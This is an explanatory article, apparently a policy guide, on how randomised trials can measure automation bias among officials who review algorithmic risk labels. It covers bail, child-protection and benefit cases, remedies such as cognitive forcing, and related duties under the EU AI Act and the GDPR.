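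Group discussion might protect against automation bias, because one person who trusts the label has to persuade the rest. It might also spread the bias if a supervisor reads out a high score and nobody wants to object. In the large Colorado county, bigger teams may have benefited more from the score, but Grimon and Mills couldn't distinguish the results of bigger and smaller teams, and team size didn't vary at random. Comparing the Dane County judge with the teams can't isolate the effect of group discussion either, because bail hearings and child-protection meetings differ in too many other ways.

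Accuracy doesn't explain the pattern well. The model in the large Colorado county had some predictive skill. Given one child who later went into foster care and one who didn't, it ranked the first child higher about 76 percent of the time. The Fribourg predictions were almost useless, yet they changed behaviour in a way the Colorado score did not. Reviewers can respond only to the accuracy they perceive, and caseworkers who rarely learn how a prediction turned out have little basis for judging accuracy.

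Officials' accountability for their decisions may matter more. In Fribourg, a prediction could become a standard for judging the caseworker. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision to dismiss a report because of the score. A reviewer in that position may follow a label without believing it. The effect on the family is the same as if the reviewer had trusted the algorithm too much, but better training about the algorithm's limits would do little to prevent it.

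### What the trials say about wrong labels

None of these results isolates mislabelled cases, so none measures automation bias directly. In Dane County, showing the label led to about 28 more cash bail orders among the 335 people for whom the tool recommended cash bail. Some of these people would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The method used earlier for the invented court could estimate how many, but it would give only a range for the loss of accuracy on wrong labels.

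In the large Colorado county, it is unclear what would count as a wrong label. The score predicts foster care, and for children with the highest score, the predicted chance of removal from home within two years was 48 percent. More than half of these children would be expected to stay at home, so a high score for a child who does stay isn't necessarily a mistake. Deciding not to investigate that child doesn't necessarily contradict the score either.

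The trial provides a limited check on omission errors. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, but with it they investigated both groups at about the same rate. If the low scores had led teams to overlook Black children in danger, hospital visits among low-scoring Black children should have risen. Grimon and Mills detected no rise, but the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups they compared, so they could have missed a moderate increase.

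Among top-scoring children whom teams didn't investigate, later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean when teams didn't have the score and 0.1 when they did (p = 0.07 for the difference). This is evidence that high scores helped teams find children they would otherwise have missed. Hospital records don't capture the harm of a needless investigation, so we can learn little from this result about the families that a misleading high score may have exposed to one.

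The Fribourg experiment comes closest to providing the necessary data. Arni and Körtner have the hidden predictions, the caseworkers' own first estimates and how long people actually stayed unemployed. About 60 percent of the predictions would have moved the caseworker's estimate in the right direction, and about 40 percent would have misled the caseworker. An analysis could compare how caseworkers handled cases with misleading predictions when they saw the prediction and when they didn't. It would first need a standard for how many meetings each job seeker should have had, and it would have to account for the effect of those meetings on how long people stayed unemployed.

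In Northampton County, the extra placements among high-scoring children could reflect better detection of danger, excessive trust in the score, or both. A blinded panel could review a sample of those children's files, including cases where the supervisor saw the score and cases where the supervisor did not, and judge whether the evidence supported removal. Until a trial includes such a review, the most direct field evidence on wrong labels comes from the faulty scores in Allegheny County, which were not randomly assigned.

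## Acting on the result

After the trial, the office can keep the labels, hide them or change how reviewers use them. If showing the labels clearly lowers accuracy, the office should hide them. Most other results fit one of four patterns.

| Result | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy rises, with no loss on mislabelled cases | Keep the labels and monitor them |
| Accuracy rises, with a loss on mislabelled cases | Keep the labels for now and test a remedy, unless the errors they cause are much worse than those they prevent |
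| Agreement rises, accuracy does not change | Find out which errors changed; accuracy alone gives no reason to keep the labels |
| No detectable effect | If the confidence interval is narrow, decide on cost and time; if it is wide, run a larger trial |

"No loss" and "does not change" are claims that a p-value above 0.05 can't support, though an equivalence test can.

The benefit office has the second pattern. In every 1,000 claims, labels prevent 85 errors on correctly labelled claims and cause 45 on mislabelled ones. If a remedy halved the errors that labels cause without reducing the number they prevent, labels would raise accuracy by about 6 percentage points instead of 4.

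The third pattern can mean that helpful and harmful influence cancel out, or that reviewers have become more willing to act without getting better at telling cases apart. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI recommendations with a design that helps people test their own hypotheses. Recommendations made participants more willing to answer "yes" but no better at telling the cases apart, and experts shifted as much as novices. In the benefit office, reviewers might investigate 40 more unjustified claims and 40 more honest ones. Total errors would stay the same, but those 40 honest families would wait for their money.

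### Deciding before seeing the label

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of reviews, found that the literature mostly recommends remedies for automation bias without evaluating how well they work. One of the better tests is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment in which 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right on three quarters of the meals.

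Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the same material in one of three "cognitive forcing" conditions, which aim to make people think before they accept advice. One group decided before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer, another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

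| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered almost half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but participants still did much worse than those without AI. With forcing, participants followed the wrong suggestion 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent when they saw it immediately. The three forcing conditions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over having them wait briefly.

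Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because forcing also made people follow correct advice less. The table implies that when the suggestion was correct, participants were right on about 72 percent of meals if they saw it at once and 67 percent with forcing. If those rough figures held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only where more than about a fifth of the labels were wrong. At the benefit office, where 15 percent are wrong, forcing would slightly lower accuracy.

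The Douglas County teams may illustrate the same trade-off. They were supposed to assess each report before opening the score, and whatever protected them from wrong scores also limited how much correct scores helped them.

Results from online workers may not carry over to officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) finds much weaker evidence of automation bias when experts did tasks from their own work, and suggests that many online participants had no incentive to check the AI. A remedy that works on online workers may therefore have less effect on officials who already check.

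Forcing also takes time and can annoy reviewers. A 30-second wait on 24,000 claims takes 200 hours a year. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and that too much disruption can reduce performance. Participants in *To Trust or to Think*, however, rated the forcing designs as only somewhat more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) and no more demanding. A busy office should still be careful, because Kazim and Tomlinson cite evidence that a heavy mental workload can make people over-rely on a system even when they don't trust it much.

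### Explanations, warnings and training

Even with explanations, participants in *To Trust or to Think* were right on only 8 percent of the meals where the AI's advice was wrong. Telling them how confident the AI was when it was unsure made no significant difference. But every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped or hurt compared with suggestions alone.

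An explanation can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. Kazim and Tomlinson describe a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants who saw an automated aid make mistakes came to distrust even reliable aids. Participants who learned why the aid might err relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have.

Both findings matter for training with known errors. If a course shows reviewers ten cases and the algorithm is wrong in all of them, they may come to distrust labels in general and start rejecting the 85 percent that are correct. A better exercise would mix correct and wrong labels in realistic proportions and explain after each case what reviewers should have concluded from the file. Zerilli and colleagues report emerging evidence from simulations that warning judges about a risk tool's low accuracy reduces automation bias, but they give no effect sizes.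 They also note that the bias has affected experts despite rigorous training.

The office can test a change to the screen by randomly assigning claims to the old or new version. To detect a rise in accuracy on mislabelled claims from 40 to 55 percent, it would need about 1,130 claims per group, of which about 170 would be mislabelled. Training is harder to test because a reviewer can't be trained for one claim and untrained for the next. The office would have to randomise reviewers instead, and it may not have enough of them.

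### Showing labels only for some cases

The office could also hide the labels most likely to be wrong. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulated this with a second model that selects which predictions to show clinicians. Hiding poor predictions helped when the clinicians were more accurate than the AI, but showing all predictions was better when the AI was more accurate.

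In the earlier sampling example, 30 percent of the benefit office's claims were doubtful, and 40 percent of the labels on those claims were wrong. That error rate is above the break-even point, so labels on doubtful claims do more harm than good. Showing labels only on routine claims would raise overall accuracy by 5.8 points, compared with 4 points for showing them on every claim, if the gains and losses per claim are the same for both types.

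Reviewers might check the remaining labels less carefully because so few are wrong. But even if they followed every wrong label on a routine claim, the gain would still be about 4.6 points. A greater worry is that they would learn to treat a missing label as a sign of trouble. The office should test selective display before adopting it, since nobody appears to have tried it on real benefit or visa decisions.

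### Changing how hard it is to override

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

Many offices create this imbalance by asking reviewers to justify only decisions that depart from the label, as Allegheny County did with its mandatory screen-ins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a documented reason for agreement too, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Agreeing then takes as much work as disagreeing, but the requirement slows every case, and reviewers may soon paste the same sentence into each file.

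A cheaper option is to audit a random sample of the decisions that match the label. In the benefit office's labelled group, 855 decisions matched the label and 90 of those were wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about 10 errors. The audit alone can't show how many of those errors the label caused, because reviewers without labels also made such errors, though half as many.

Zerilli and colleagues report that holding people accountable for their decisions seems to counteract automation bias. The effect probably depends on what reviewers must defend. Reviewers have a reason to read the file if they must defend the decision itself, but having to defend only overrides gives them a reason to follow the label.

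### Keeping a small unlabelled group

After the trial, the office can keep hiding the label on a random 5 percent of claims. If it handles 24,000 claims a year, 1,200 will be unlabelled. The Dutch ministry's monitoring, which compares visa decisions with the algorithm's advice, has no unlabelled group.

The agreement rate gives the earliest warning because the office doesn't have to wait to learn the right answers. Each quarter, it can compare 300 unlabelled claims with 5,700 labelled ones and estimate the 13-point difference in agreement to within about 5 points. If the difference grows to 25 points, reviewers are relying on the labels much more than they did in the trial.

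Accuracy takes longer to measure. If a panel checks 1,200 claims from each group over a year, the office can estimate the overall gain to within about 3 percentage points and the loss on mislabelled claims to within about 10. These estimates are precise enough to detect that labels have become harmful, but not to detect small changes.

Hiding helpful labels leads to about 48 more wrong decisions a year in this case. The office can avoid many of them with the duplicate review described earlier, in which a second reviewer sees the label before the decision goes out.

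Monitoring matters because the trial measured one model, one caseload and one set of staff. A software update or a change in benefit rules can push the share of wrong labels past the break-even point. Improving the model can also change how people work, and Zerilli and colleagues report that automation bias tends to get worse as systems get better. Suppose staff check a new model's labels less often, and their accuracy on mislabelled claims falls by 50 points instead of 30. If only 5 percent of the new labels are wrong, they will cause 25 errors per 1,000 claims instead of 45, even though automation bias is stronger.

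Reviewers also change over time. Kazim and Tomlinson suggest that the Dutch school-board experiments found no extra deference to algorithms partly because participants weren't used to them, and that officials who use AI every day may respond differently. Reviewers hired after the labels were introduced may never have learned to judge a file without one.

Before introducing a new model, the office can run it on recent claims without showing reviewers its labels, and count how many labels change. If 2 percent change, the old result probably still applies, but if 20 percent change, the office should go back to hiding half of the labels until it has a new result.

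### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers, who develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may tend to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the Act seems to be the first EU law to explicitly name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

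These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as public benefits, asylum and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems in service before those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is uncertain whether the Act covers the Dutch visa system, because the Algorithm Register describes it as a set of simple if-then rules, which may not meet the Act's definition of AI.

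The Act doesn't say how much automation bias is too much. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will merely warn users about it. They argue that because oversight has to be effective, providers should have to show that their measures work, and deployers should share this duty where they control the causes of the bias, such as workload. This is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the Act. They also suggest that testing oversight arrangements experimentally could be the "gold standard", though they doubt that lawmakers would require such a costly step for every high-risk system.

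Because the Act mentions only over-reliance, it may also encourage providers to design systems that people overrule too often. The benefit office could eliminate automation bias by hiding every label, but it would then make 40 more errors per 1,000 claims. An experiment can reveal these added errors if it measures accuracy on both correctly labelled and mislabelled cases.

### When a score counts as the decision

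Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. After *OQ v Land Hessen*, the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, an office can't safely assume that Article 22 doesn't apply just because a person reviews every case.

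SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay, and banks used the score to decide on loans. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, this ruling rested on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The EU judges also worried that if only the bank's final step counted as the decision, applicants could lose their right to meaningful information about the logic behind the score.

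The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly," and a commentary on the legal site Mondaq asks what the phrase means in practice. An experiment can help because a high agreement rate doesn't prove strong influence. If officials refuse 95 percent of applicants with a bad score when they see the score and 94 percent when they don't, the score has very little effect on their decisions. A label can also have a large effect when agreement is low. In the invented visa figures from earlier, officers refused only a third of "intensive" applications, but the label caused 39 percent of those refusals.

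It isn't clear which of these a court would consider decisive. The finding in SCHUFA concerned how regularly refusal followed a low score, which resembles an agreement rate, but the words "draws strongly" suggest influence. An office should therefore report both figures. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a decision can still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR when the AI Act's oversight duties are met, because the court looked at how the decision was made in practice and not just at who was formally responsible for it.

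British administrative law offers other grounds for a challenge. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an official who follows a label without reflection may be unlawfully "fettering" their discretion, and that one who relies on it without learning the facts may breach the duty of inquiry. When they wrote in 2023, the courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

### What an experiment can prove about human review

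An experiment can show that labels change reviewers' decisions, and by how much on average, but not that a label changed the decision in a particular case. Laux and Ruschemeier make a similar point about lawsuits, which usually concern one or a few decisions, whereas proving a psychological bias normally takes many. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by using time stamps to see how long an official had a file open. A field experiment would give those experts much better evidence than they usually have, especially if it took place in the same office and with the same version of the tool as the disputed decision.

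Finding that the label had no influence doesn't prove that the review was meaningful. A reviewer who ignores both the label and the file and approves everyone would show no automation bias. A gain in accuracy doesn't prove it either, since reviewers who copy a very accurate label will also make few mistakes.

The most direct evidence of meaningful review is how often reviewers reject a wrong label when the file contradicts it. The benefit office's reviewers caught some of the algorithm's errors, reaching the right decision on 40 percent of mislabelled claims, compared with 70 percent when they worked without labels. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a minimum rate. The 40 percent figure also doesn't measure other legally relevant factors, such as whether reviewers have the authority to overrule the algorithm, have time to read the file, and can give the claimant a reason of their own.
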